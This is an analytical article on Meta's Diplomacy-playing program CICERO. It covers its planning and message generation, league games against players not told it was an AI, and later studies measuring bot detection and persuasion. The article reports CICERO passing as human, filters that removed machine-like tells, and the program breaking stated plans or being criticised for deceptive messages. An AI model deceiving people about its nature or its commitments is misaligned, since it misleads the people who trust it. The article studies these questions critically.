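# Human players' assessments of CICERO's persuasion, cooperation and humanlikeness

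## Diplomacy and how CICERO negotiates

CICERO is a computer program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in written English. Meta announced it in November 2022. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the announcement, reported that the program had scored more than twice the human average in an online league and that people often preferred working with it to working with other people. The claim about people's preferences is harder to check than the score, because good moves and good conversation can both win games of Diplomacy, and separating their effects takes some knowledge of the game and of how the program works.

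Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954, and it has been on sale since 1959. Meta AI likens it to a combination of Risk, poker and the television show Survivor. The game is set in the years before the First World War, and each of its seven players controls one power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey). The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power can keep as many armies and fleets as it holds supply centres, so when a player takes a centre from a neighbour, the player gains a unit and the neighbour loses one. Russia begins with four centres and the other powers with three, and a player who holds 18 wins outright.

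Most games stop well short of that, by agreement or at a set date. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), CICERO's league games ended after the game year 1908. Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres, so ten centres earned four times as much as five.

Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Players first talk, usually in private and in pairs, and they can promise anything without being bound by it. Then everyone writes orders in secret, and the orders all take effect at once, with no dice rolls. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) allows fifteen minutes of talk before most turns, while the online league's blitz games allowed five.

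### Why a power needs help

Every unit has a strength of one. If a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army holding in Burgundy, the result is a standoff and neither army moves. France can order a second army, in Gascony, to support the attack. That army gives up its own move and adds its strength, which makes the attack two against one. The army from Marseilles then enters Burgundy, and the German army must retreat or leave the board.

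If France has no army to spare in Gascony, an English army in Picardy, which also borders Burgundy, can give the same support, because units can support those of other players. France then depends on England's written order, which must name the exact move. If France attacks from Paris instead, the support is void. An attack on Picardy from any province other than Burgundy also cancels it. England may have promised its help to Germany too, or never have meant to give it, and France will learn this only when the players reveal their orders.

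In the rulebook's sample game, Turkey needs Austria's help to take Rumania. In spring 1902 Turkey attacks with a strength of two and fails, because two other units support the Russian fleet there. In the fall Turkey attacks again and cancels one of the two supports itself. The attack succeeds because one Austrian army supports it and another cancels the remaining Russian support by attacking Galicia. Without Austria, each side would have had a strength of two, and the attack would have failed.

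Trust matters in Diplomacy even though players often lie. Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* warn new players that someone who lies all the time will end up with no willing allies. But only one player can win outright, so alliances tend to break down eventually. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a betrayer often has to prepare the attack on the board while reassuring the victim in conversation.

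### From prediction to message

CICERO combines a language model with a planning program that chooses its moves. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. It was trained on internet text to learn general English, and then on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy.net to learn how Diplomacy players write. CICERO starts each message from a set of planned orders for itself and for the player it is writing to. This set links the planner to the language model, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues call it an intent in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

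In an example from CICERO's developers, CICERO plays Austria and asks Italy to support its move into Bohemia. Italy asks whether Austria could support an Italian move into Bulgaria in return, and CICERO has to answer.

CICERO begins by predicting each player's orders. A model trained on human games uses the board, the recent orders and the conversation so far to estimate how likely each player is to choose various sets of orders. CICERO keeps the 35 most likely sets for each player and refines the estimates by planning. It does this one partner at a time because conversations are private. France has not read the messages between Austria and Italy, for example, so a prediction of French orders should not depend on them.

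CICERO then chooses its own orders. It samples a thousand combinations of what the other six players might do, giving more weight to combinations that look like the result of private deals it cannot see. It picks the orders with the best expected final score against these combinations, with a slight preference for orders consistent with what it has already said. In the example, Austria's army in Vienna will go to Bohemia, and its unit in Serbia will support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

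The intent also needs orders for Italy. CICERO considers only orders that its planner rates as reasonably likely for Italy and that a person might plausibly mention in such a conversation. From these it chooses the set that is best for itself as Austria, which here includes Italian support from Tyrolia for the Austrian move into Bohemia. CICERO can still suggest a better move for Italy than the one Italy had in mind, because the planner's estimate of how likely a move is depends partly on how much it benefits the player making it.

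The language model then writes several candidate messages based on the intent, the board and the conversation. In the example, CICERO agrees to the trade and tells Italy that Serbia has its orders. Changing the intent changes the messages considerably. In another position, where CICERO played England and planned to land an army in Belgium, it asked France for support there. When it planned instead to land in Norway and help France into Belgium, it offered France support.

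To test how much the intents contributed, two expert players rated messages in 126 game situations. They judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan when the model was given intents, compared with 83% when it had only the game state and the conversation. They thought 37% of messages were notably good with intents and 29% without. Both experts were authors of the paper, but they did not know which version had written each message. They judged only the text, so the ratings don't measure whether the messages would persuade a player.

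Filters then throw out candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or look strategically costly, and CICERO sends one of the survivors.

After each message, sent or received, the program plans again. Bakhtin and colleagues show what this does with a position in which CICERO, as France, has proposed to England that they stop fighting:

| England's reply | CICERO's new plan |
|---|---|
| Agrees to withdraw if France does too | Predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw; pulls back its fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast |
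| Refuses, citing earlier attacks | Predicts about a 90% chance of an attack; attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
| Agrees, if France also moves out of Kiel and Holland | Pulls back the fleet, but keeps the armies where they are |

During play, CICERO estimates how likely another player is to make a promised move, given the conversation and what that player would gain by doing something else. It has no separate test for whether a message is a lie. The third reply does not get CICERO to move its armies because leaving Kiel and Holland would expose it too much, however friendly the offer.

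In blitz games, CICERO did not always update its plan after each message. To keep up, Brown and colleagues ran a separate copy of the message-writing system for each of the six conversations, and only a message from the partner in that conversation could interrupt it. A reply to Italy might therefore be based on a plan made just before Turkey's latest message. CICERO also reused an intent for several messages when nothing new had come in. At the end of the turn it played its most recent plan, which could differ from the plan it had when it made an earlier promise.

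### Expected score and human habit

The planner has to predict what people will do, and the two obvious ways of doing so both fail. One is to copy human play. Brown and colleagues give an example in which a model trained purely by imitation, playing England, put a 94% probability on shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, and the model gave Belgium 85%, even though England had not agreed to this. In human games, such thanks nearly always follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to associate the thanks with the move. An opponent who noticed this could have used false thanks to get the model to make bad moves.

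Another way to train a program is to have it play against copies of itself until it finds strong moves, as the best chess programs do. In a game with allies, this can produce a style that people do not understand or expect. An earlier program from the same group beat people at two-player versions of no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages, but did poorly in games with several human players.

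CICERO's planning method, piKL, is a compromise. It assumes that each player wants a good result and also tends to play as people usually do. In the calculation, every player maximises

*u* − λ*D*

where *u* is the player's expected share of the final score, *D* measures how far the player's choices stray from the human-imitation model (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), and λ sets the price of straying. With a large λ, the prediction stays close to what people normally do in that position after that conversation. A small λ lets it drift towards whatever scores best. The estimates of *u* come from a network that learned through self-play without any dialogue, under a similar pull towards human habits.

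For its predictions, CICERO used six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3, to allow for both calculating players and those who play by habit. Ignoring an adjustment for how uncertain the position is, piKL at λ = 0.3 multiplies a move's odds, relative to human habit, by about 2.7 if the move is worth an extra 30 percentage points of the final score. At λ = 0.001, an extra 0.1 percentage points has the same effect.

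When CICERO chose its own orders, λ was only 0.003. The conversation therefore strongly influenced what CICERO expected other players to do, but had much less influence on its own orders. CICERO preferred the plan that matched its messages when two plans were about equally good, but it could depart from those messages when another plan was clearly better.

### One turn at a time

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only through the orders that players would give in the current turn, and did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. It could not work out that helping Italy now might lead Italy to help it three turns later, or that breaking a promise might lose it that help. An intent also could not represent a decision to ask a question, explain a move or reveal information to influence another player.

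This is hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which Meta AI wrote that CICERO can work out that it will need a particular player later in the game and then plan how to win that player's favour. Some of its messages do give that impression, since it discussed long-term plans with allies, and its intents included a short forecast of orders for the next turn. But the forecast came from a model that imitates people, and the friendly talk about the future came from a language model that had learned such talk from people. The planner looked ahead in that it valued positions by the final score they were likely to lead to, but it did not count goodwill as part of a position. A human ally could easily mistake the messages for a long-term commitment that the program had never calculated.

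### Three separate questions

The original evaluation measured whether CICERO won. Wongkamjan and colleagues object that this does not show whether its language or its strategy was responsible. They also note that press coverage had already credited CICERO with skill at negotiation and trickery, and with passing for human. These are different abilities, and CICERO's design gives reasons to expect different results for each.

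CICERO can pass as a person without influencing other players. Whether it passes depends on its wording and timing, and on whether any player is looking for a bot. Its language model was trained on millions of messages from real games, so it has a good chance of passing, particularly when players have five minutes to handle six conversations.

Persuasion means changing what another player does, so measuring it requires knowing what that player would have done otherwise. This matters more than usual with CICERO because it proposes moves that its model already predicts its partner is fairly likely to make. A partner who follows a proposal might have made the same move anyway.

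Cooperation is visible on the board when a support order matches the move it is meant to help. It can happen without persuasion, when two players want the same thing, and even without talk, when one guesses the other's move correctly. It can also be one-sided, since Italy's support for the move into Bohemia helps Austria whether or not Austria's unit in Serbia supports the move into Bulgaria.

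## The league games in which players were not told about CICERO

The claim that CICERO plays Diplomacy as well as people do is based mainly on its results in one online league. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in 40 blitz games on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 people, and nobody told them beforehand that one of their opponents was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate before each set of orders and could not see one another's usernames during a game. CICERO sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play.

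That is about 130 messages a game, or an average of about 22 to each opponent. A game that runs from 1901 to 1908 has 16 negotiation periods, so each opponent received one or two messages per period on average. The results that Bakhtin and colleagues published show that 37 of the 82 people met CICERO only once. Two people met it eleven times, but without usernames they could hardly have known that it was the same opponent each time.

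### The league and its players

Two co-authors of the CICERO paper, Markus Zijlstra and Karthik Konath, very probably started the league in which CICERO played. In the hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2022), Zijlstra invited readers to join a series of blitz games that the two had started in July. Like CICERO's games, these took place on webDiplomacy.net, with five-minute negotiations and a 1908 finish. When Meta's researchers answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, they credited "Markus" with getting people to play and keeping the field balanced. Zijlstra's article does not mention AI.

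Zijlstra counted more than 50 finished games in roughly the first two and a half months. At that rate, players would have finished about 40 more during the eight-week trial, so CICERO may have played in most of the league's games in that period.

The strength of CICERO's opponents is hard to judge. The Reddit account described a mixture of newcomers and experienced players who had done well in other tournaments. A player in the same discussion who had finished ahead of CICERO twice and behind it once also saw a wide range of skill, but nobody whom Diplomacy players would rank at the very top. The player later added that some of the people who had helped design and test the format were pretty good. CICERO's results therefore show how it performed against a mixed group in a fairly new format, but don't show how it would do against the best players with more time to talk.

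### Scores and rankings

CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. Under the league's sum-of-squares system, an outright win scores 100%. Otherwise, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. If a game ends with the players holding 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%. The player with eight centres scores 27%, which is close to CICERO's average.

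Meta's statement that CICERO scored more than twice the human average is correct but a little flattering, because any rise in CICERO's score lowers the human average. CICERO averaged 25.8%, which left 74.2% for the other six players, or 12.4% each. Seven equal players would average 14.3%, and CICERO scored about 1.8 times that, which is still a large margin over 40 games.

CICERO ranked tenth of 83 participants by average score. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game against it, so a single good game was enough to give them a high average. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, CICERO ranked fourth, which is the basis for Meta's "top 10%" figure. Among the 19 who played at least five, it ranked second, well behind a player who averaged 35.1% over eleven games.

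The comparison among those 19 is the most informative because it leaves out people who had one lucky game. It is still slightly uneven, because the human averages come only from games that included CICERO, so everyone on the list had to play against CICERO except CICERO itself.

The league also included an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which CICERO won. Participants could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. This rule helped those who played often, since they could discard their poor results. Only six participants played five or more games. The tournament win adds little evidence beyond the 40-game average.

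The fixed ending may have affected the scores too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that stopping in 1908 helped CICERO. One of CICERO's developers replied in the comments that it had hurt CICERO, because the program is good at endgames, and pointed out that a related program called Diplodocus had won a no-press tournament without fixed end dates. That tournament is good evidence of tactical strength, but it doesn't show how a later finish would have affected CICERO, because in a longer game with negotiation people would also have had more time to discover what kind of ally it was.

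The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* raises a different objection, that a computer has an unfair advantage in holding six conversations at once. CICERO could write to all six opponents, while a person with five minutes has to neglect some of them. This may matter a good deal, since the top 5% of webDiplomacy players by rating send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. CICERO could send that many messages without choosing what to say any better than a person does.

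### One suspicion after a game

Bakhtin and colleagues give brief evidence that CICERO passed as human. They report that no message sent during the 40 games indicated that a player believed an AI was taking part. In a chat after one game, a player mentioned suspecting that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead other players in the league to identify CICERO as an AI.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that CICERO passed as a human player with 82 people. In one sense it clearly did, since these people came to play a normal game, negotiated with CICERO for up to two hours, and carried on as if it were a person. A formal test would have made them suspicious, so an undisclosed game better shows what people notice when they have no reason to look for an AI.

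It is much weaker evidence about whether they could have found the bot if they had tried. In a Turing test, a judge knows that one of the parties may be a machine, asks questions to find out, and then has to decide. Nobody asked the league players to do this. A player who found CICERO's messages a bit odd could have attributed them to haste or inexperience and gone back to the game.

Players who suspected a bot had a reason to say so, since they could have rallied the others against it. But they also had a reason to keep quiet, because an opponent's predictable habits are more useful to a player who alone knows about them. A player could also have had a vague doubt that didn't seem worth typing out with two minutes left on the clock.

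The trial also had no baseline for suspicion. Online players sometimes mistake clumsy or unresponsive people for bots, and Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how often anyone in the league suspected a human opponent. Players voiced suspicion of CICERO only once in 240 individual encounters, but without the corresponding number for human opponents, this can't show that CICERO seemed as human as they did.

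Hidden usernames made detection harder still. A player who noticed something strange in August had no username to link it to similar behavior in September. In Diplomacy World, Zijlstra gives ordinary reasons for the anonymity. Players who betray an ally don't have to fear revenge in the next game, and nobody arrives with existing friendships. Zijlstra also thought the time pressure made it harder for players to form emotional bonds. These conditions suited a program that planned its messages one turn at a time.

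### How CICERO avoided standing out

The language model often wrote messages that could have revealed that CICERO was not human. Experts labelled 444 of 1,810 messages (about a quarter) from 11 development games against people as nonsense. Bakhtin and colleagues also give an example from a game against one of the paper's authors. CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice, but later told Italy that it didn't like the move. When Italy protested that CICERO had suggested it and added that Venice would hold, CICERO replied that everything was fine.

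To catch such messages, the developers trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from damaged ones. They damaged some messages by changing one place or power to another, such as Paris to Picardy. In others, they hid half the words and had a weaker language model fill the gaps without seeing the game. They also made sets of bad explanations, wrong numbers and misplaced negatives, because the dialogue model was prone to these mistakes. A draft failed if its score exceeded the threshold on any classifier.

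This filter rejected about 53% of the messages that CICERO generated in the league games. In a test on 362 messages that experts had labelled, it caught 83% of the nonsense, so some nonsense must have reached the players. A second filter, which checked drafts against CICERO's planned orders, rejected about 19%.

At the start of a game, the model had no conversation to continue, and its style varied a lot. The developers therefore had Diplomacy experts write sample openings. CICERO picked two of these at random and added them to the model's input as if it had already sent them to other players. The model then wrote its real opening in the same style, so human writers had some influence on opponents' first impressions of CICERO. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, the judges preferred the one written with this help in 73% of cases.

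Other rules dealt with particular bad habits:

- **Talk about real life.** The training data contained a lot of chat about players' lives, earlier games and problems with the website. The model imitated this and made things up. The developers blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet".
- **Short replies.** A dull message tends to produce another dull message. CICERO could not open a turn's conversation with fewer than 20 characters, or send two messages that short in a row to the same player. In a sample of 1,330 drafts, this rule caught 10%.
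- **Repetition.** CICERO could not send the same message twice in a turn. This rule caught 3.8% of the sample.

The developers introduced these rules mainly to improve the conversation, but the rules also removed some of the clearest signs of a machine. The block on personal topics is the best example. A player checking whether an opponent was human might well ask where they lived or what time it was there. CICERO had no true answer, and the filter would have blocked many false ones. An opponent who ignored such a question would look suspicious in a Turing test but merely busy in a blitz game.

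CICERO's developers had trained a model on human games to predict how long a player would wait before sending a message, and they knew that an unnatural rhythm might reveal the program. But the training data did not record when turns began and ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it. In the league, CICERO used the model only to decide whether to send a message at all. It then waited 15 seconds, or longer if it needed more time to plan and write the message.

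CICERO's fixed delay was a workaround for missing data, and it was hard to spot mainly because of the blitz format. Opponents were switching between several conversations, and Zijlstra notes that blitz players don't expect an instant response, because everyone is talking to everyone else at the same time. CICERO also took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, which made the rhythm less regular.

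Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the format also explains why CICERO's remaining mistakes drew so little comment, because players were under time pressure and people sometimes make similar mistakes. A hurried person may well forget what they proposed a few minutes ago, as CICERO did with Venice. The developers expected games with longer negotiation periods to be harder for CICERO, since players then discuss their plans in more detail. The league games didn't test how long CICERO would have gone undetected under those conditions.

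### The decision not to tell the players

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players about CICERO. They wanted to find out whether it could pass as a person when players had no warning, and they thought a warning would make the comparison of scores unfair. People behave differently towards programs than towards other people, and in Diplomacy this directly affects who wins. If players refuse to ally with a bot, its score partly reflects their attitude to bots.

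The second reason had some support from earlier no-press trials by the same group, in which several players said they had tried to work out which power was the bot so that they could attack it. They often failed because, without messages, they had little evidence. In a game with negotiation, they would have had much more.

Disclosure doesn't always ruin a program's results. The developer who replied to Zvi Mowshowitz also described the 200-game no-press tournament that Diplodocus won in January 2022, in which players knew that every game contained one bot. This only partly answers the worry about CICERO, because a program that sends no messages is hard to single out and doesn't need anyone to trust what it writes.

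Not telling players about CICERO was a reasonable choice for measuring its playing strength, but it means the scores only show how CICERO did among people who thought it was a person. Some of their trust in it may have depended on that belief, and the league games can't show how much.

The players did have a general notice from WebDiplomacy, which tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some game modes let them play against AI agents. A blog post from the day of the announcement, *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), treats this as a warning that an automated opponent was possible. The warning was weak, because a player who read that some modes include bots could reasonably conclude that the other modes do not.

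After the trial, the developers told all the participants that they had played with an AI, asked for permission to publish their conversations, and offered ways to contact the authors directly. They had also used software to remove personal information from messages before CICERO received them. These steps gave players some control over what happened to their words, but players learned about the AI too late to choose whether to take part.

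The harm to players was probably small. A blitz game takes two hours at most, and players expect that strangers may deceive them. But agreeing to be deceived about moves on a board is different from agreeing to be the subject of an experiment. Some players spent an evening on it, and the best human player in the tournament finished behind a program that players had not been told about.

Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* describes the webDiplomacy community as extremely receptive to the researchers. Kestas, a co-owner of the site, told Vice that Meta had earned goodwill by helping modernise the interface. Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on CICERO, said that the team took extreme care over privacy and treated research ethics as part of the challenge. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official said that participants found the event fun. Kestas, Goff and MetaAI_Official had all worked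 with or for Meta. Bakhtin and colleagues did not publish a survey of how the 82 players felt when they learned the truth, or say how many refused permission to publish.

Other writers were more uneasy about openness. The Conversation warned that a program able to persuade people and build relationships could easily be misused, and recalled the criticism of Facebook, Meta's social network, for an experiment in manipulating its users' emotions. Like the league players, those users had not been asked first. *We need to talk about Cicero* complains that Meta's paper failed to flag deceptive behaviour in CICERO's games that other researchers later reported. This matters for the players too, since they could judge what they had taken part in only from what Meta chose to disclose.

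Meta's researchers saw value in disclosure in other settings. When discussing how people might misuse programs like CICERO to manipulate others, they point to laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political uses. Such laws don't cover board games, but players have much the same interest in disclosure, because a person deciding whether to trust a partner may want to know whether that partner is a bot.

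The blog post on CICERO's blitz play suggested running the study again with an explicit warning, to see whether good players would find weaknesses to exploit or join forces against the program once they had spotted it. Wongkamjan and colleagues later held games in which players had to say which opponents they thought were AI.

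## Games in which players knew that bots were present

Wongkamjan and colleagues told players before each game that a computer would take part, and asked them to guess which opponents it controlled. They ran 24 games and published the results in August 2024. CICERO won most of the games, as expected from its results in the league. The guesses are harder to interpret, because most of the opponents in each game were copies of CICERO, and a player could score well by guessing that every opponent was a computer.

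Each game had two to four human players, and CICERO took the remaining seats. Across the 24 games, humans held 69 seats and CICERO held 99. A typical player therefore faced four copies of CICERO and two other people, whereas a league player faced one CICERO and five other people.

The players came from Diplomacy forums, including communities on Discord and Reddit, and received at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike the league players, they knew the purpose of the study, gave their consent and could withdraw. Some played more than once, so fewer than 69 people filled the 69 seats. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that CICERO also beat top players but give no ratings, so the general standard of play is about as hard to judge as in the league.

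### What players did each turn

Before anyone could talk, each player entered initial orders, the ones they would give if the turn ended there. The researchers took CICERO's initial orders from its planner, which had to choose intents anyway. Players then had ten minutes to negotiate. They marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also recorded whether they thought a person or a computer was playing each of the other powers. At the end of the turn they submitted their final orders. Games typically finished after 14 movement turns, or seven game years, one year fewer than in the league.

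The initial orders and the labels let researchers study persuasion and lying directly, which the league data did not allow, but they also added to the players' work. Based on the message counts, there were roughly 240 messages sent and received per human seat, or about 17 per ten-minute turn, all of which needed labels. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that the volume of messages may have overwhelmed inexperienced players early in the game, and suggest that fifteen-minute turns might have improved the conversation.

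The players exchanged 27,665 messages, of which CICERO sent 20,270. Nearly half of the messages passed between copies of CICERO, so no human player saw them. Each CICERO seat sent about 205 messages a game and each human seat about 107. Message volume alone may have helped players tell the bots from the humans.

### How well players identified CICERO

Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the guesses with the F-score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a player's "bot" guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the bots that the player finds. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

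*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a player faces four bots and two people, and labels three opponents as bots, two of them correctly. Her precision is 2/3 and her recall is 2/4, which gives an F-score of 0.57. If she then correctly labels one more opponent as a bot, her precision, recall and F-score all rise to 3/4.

In the study, players' average F-score for identifying the bot rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. People playing against CICERO for the first time reached 0.77, and returning players did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that players could identify the bot reliably, though not perfectly, and that CICERO can no longer pass as human once people know that bots may be present.

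An F-score of 0.81 needs a baseline, because a player can score almost as high without telling bots from people. Suppose a player faces four bots and two people and labels all six as bots. Recall is 1 because the player finds every bot, precision is 2/3 because four of the six labels are right, and the F-score is 0.80.

The paper does not compare players' results with those from labelling every opponent a bot, but its seat counts allow that comparison for the study as a whole. Every game had two to four human players, who filled 69 seats in all, so between 63% and 68% of their opponents must have been bots. Labelling every opponent a bot would have produced an average F-score between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how many games had two, three or four human players and on how the scores are averaged. The results for first-time players and for all players at the end of the game both fall within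 this range.

This matters only if the researchers computed the F-score on the bots. They could instead have measured how well players picked out the people, or averaged the two scores. The choice makes a great difference, as the following calculations for a table with four bots and two human opponents show:

| Player's guesses | F-score for finding bots | F-score for finding people | Average of the two |
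|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone a bot | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Tosses a coin for each opponent | about 0.57 | about 0.40 | about 0.49 |
| Misses one bot and accuses one person | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues describe the 0.81 only as the average F-score of identification by turn, which leaves unclear whether it measures how well players found bots, how well they found people, or an average of the two. The caption of their graph refers to identifying other players as CICERO, which suggests that they scored the bots. If so, the final score is about what a player would get by calling everyone a bot. Under either of the other readings, it is far above what a careless guesser could get. The number of people whom players mistook for bots would settle the question, but they do not publish it.

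To reach an F-score of 0.81, even a player who never mistakes a person for a bot has to find 68% of the bots. So if the score measures how well players identified bots, they had labelled at least about two thirds of the CICERO seats as bots by the end. That is a big change from the league, where only one player is known to have suspected CICERO. Most of these players called CICERO a bot, and in that sense it did not pass as human. But they may have called the human players bots nearly as often, in which case CICERO would have seemed hardly less human than they did.

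The rise during the game is more informative than the final level, though it also has several possible explanations. The obvious one is that players noticed differences between CICERO and the people as the game went on, because they had more messages to compare and could check promises against moves. CICERO also had more chances to contradict itself. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, Lee quotes Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, as saying that CICERO's messages are "garbage" to anyone who follows them over a whole game. Such messages would be easier to spot in the seventh year than in the first.

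Players may also have learned during the game how many bots there were. Wongkamjan and colleagues report telling players that a computer was playing, but not whether they mentioned that it usually held four of the seven seats. A player who expected a single bot would have begun by accusing one opponent, and even a correct guess would have scored only 0.40. The score would have risen as the player grew suspicious of more opponents and labelled them as bots too. Tossing a coin for each opponent after the first turn and calling everyone a bot by the end would raise the score from about 0.57 to 0.80, almost exactly the rise that the study found.

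The same problem affects the comparison between first-time and returning players. Returning players had seen how CICERO writes and may have become better at recognising it. They also had reason to expect several bots in the game, which would have raised their scores even if they learned nothing from CICERO's messages. People who enjoyed the first game, or did well in it, may also have been more likely to come back.

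In a later series of games in the same format, three or four players usually lost all their centres and were eliminated before the end. Human players held fewer centres than CICERO on average, so they were probably more likely to be eliminated. If the researchers stopped scoring guesses about eliminated powers, the remaining opponents would have included a higher share of bots, and calling everyone a bot would have scored more than 0.80 late in the game. With four bots and one person left, it would score 0.89.

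Players were probably not guessing blindly, however, since they admitted to lying to CICERO much more often than to one another. Lee writes that people lied more to CICERO once they had recognised it as an AI. The published figures compare lies told to CICERO with lies told to people, rather than lies before and after recognition, but they do point to some ability to tell the two apart. Players themselves were not very confident, and agreed in fewer than three in ten survey responses that they could identify all the AIs.

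Skaggs and Crandall (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, report players' guesses about who was a bot in a way that avoids most of these problems. They used a different game, in which players spend tokens on helping or attacking one another and try to become popular, and trained bots on the choices of experienced human players. Participants knew that four of their seven associates were bots and three were human, so nobody could score better merely by working out the number of bots. They labelled 56.7% of their associates correctly. Labelling every associate a bot would have been right 57.1% of the time, so the participants could not tell the bots from the people. CICERO's players probably did better than this, but their F-scores do not show by how much.

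### Wins and supply centres

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats (59%), so it could be expected to win about 14 games if every seat had the same chance. A simple binomial calculation gives about a 1% chance of winning at least 20 by luck.

Wins per seat give a better idea of the difference in strength. CICERO won 20 times from 99 seats, or 20%, while people won at most four times from 69, or 6%. Seven equal players would each win 14% of the time. CICERO was therefore more than three times as likely as a human player to win from a given seat. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not define a win, but because games normally stopped after 14 turns, it presumably means finishing with the most supply centres rather than reaching 18.

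CICERO also finished with more centres on average than people did with every one of the seven powers:

| Power | Human average | CICERO average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

This comparison doesn't depend on how many seats CICERO had. The human players did worse, and drawing weaker powers probably doesn't explain it. They played France, usually considered the easiest power, 14 times and England only five times. An even draw would have given each power about ten human players, so the imbalance probably helped them a little.

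The size of the gap varies widely between powers. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people do about as well as CICERO with powers that need careful coordination of armies and fleets, such as Italy, but fall behind with powers that have little coast, such as Austria. France and England fit this explanation reasonably well, but Turkey also needs both fleets and armies to expand, yet people playing it finished with barely one centre. There were about ten human games per power, and five for England, so a few bad results could account for some of these differences, but the gaps for Austria and Turkey are so large that luck alone seems an unlikely explanation.

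A second series of disclosed games gives a weaker result in the same direction. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports twelve games in the same format with 41 human players, two to five in each game. CICERO won eight. If CICERO filled all the other seats, it had 43 of 84, and would have won about six games if every seat had an equal chance. With those odds, it would win eight or more by luck about one time in five.

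Some of the human players in these games were novices who barely knew the rules, and the researchers gave many players advice generated by CICERO on randomly chosen turns. The novices should have made winning easier for CICERO and the advice harder, so the lower win rate isn't evidence that people had learned to beat it. Gu and colleagues paid $70 a game plus up to $29 for good results, which at least gave players a reason to try to win.

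### What else had changed since the league

The warning was only one of many differences between these games and the league:

| | League games | Games with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO's seats | One of seven | Three to five of seven |
| Negotiation before each set of orders | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
| Usual length | 16 movement turns | 14 movement turns |
| Players | Members of an online league | Paid recruits from Diplomacy forums |
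| Extra tasks | None | Initial orders, message labels and guesses about opponents |

Several of these changes could have made CICERO easier to identify, even without a formal warning. Bakhtin and colleagues had suspected that time pressure helped to hide its mistakes, and the new games doubled the time for each negotiation. With several copies in a game, players could notice the same habits in more than one opponent. Players also had to label each message as true or false, so they had to pay attention to messages that a league player might have skimmed. CICERO was public by then, so people who followed Diplomacy forums may already have read about how it writes. Still, a warning probably makes people much more likely to act on what they notice.

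People wrote less to CICERO in the games with a warning than in the league, but the warning may not be the cause. In the league, CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages a game. It wrote about 132 of these, and its opponents wrote the other 160, or about 27 each. In the games with a warning, each person sent each copy of CICERO only 18 to 20 messages, despite having much more time to write. The same people wrote even less to one another, about 15 to 17 messages to each human opponent, so the drop doesn't show that people lose interest in talking to an opponent that may be a bot. The extra work, or the number of messages they had to read, may explain much of it. CICERO also wrote to people more than they wrote to it, so some of their messages were probably just replies.

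Pay and recruitment could have affected the results in either direction. A guaranteed $70 might attract people who care less about winning than league players do, but it might also persuade strong players to give up three hours for an experiment. Without ratings for the participants, the higher share of wins cannot show that CICERO did better against warned players than it had in the league. The measures also differ, since the league figure is an average share of the score and the later figure is a share of wins.

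The league left open how CICERO would do if players could single it out and attack it, and the number of bots matters most for this question. Six people who discover one bot can easily do this, but three people who discover four bots cannot, and they have only each other as allies if they refuse to work with any of the bots. Many players in the later games therefore had to deal with CICERO whether they trusted it or not. Its 20 wins show that it could still outplay people who had been warned, but not how it would have done alone against six people who knew which power it was playing.

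## Measuring persuasion by comparing plans with final orders

A player who follows one of CICERO's suggestions may have already planned that move. Wongkamjan and colleagues could check this in the games with a warning, because every player had entered initial orders before the talking began. They found that a suggestion from another person was about twice as likely to change a player's orders as one from CICERO.

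### From a message to a change of plan

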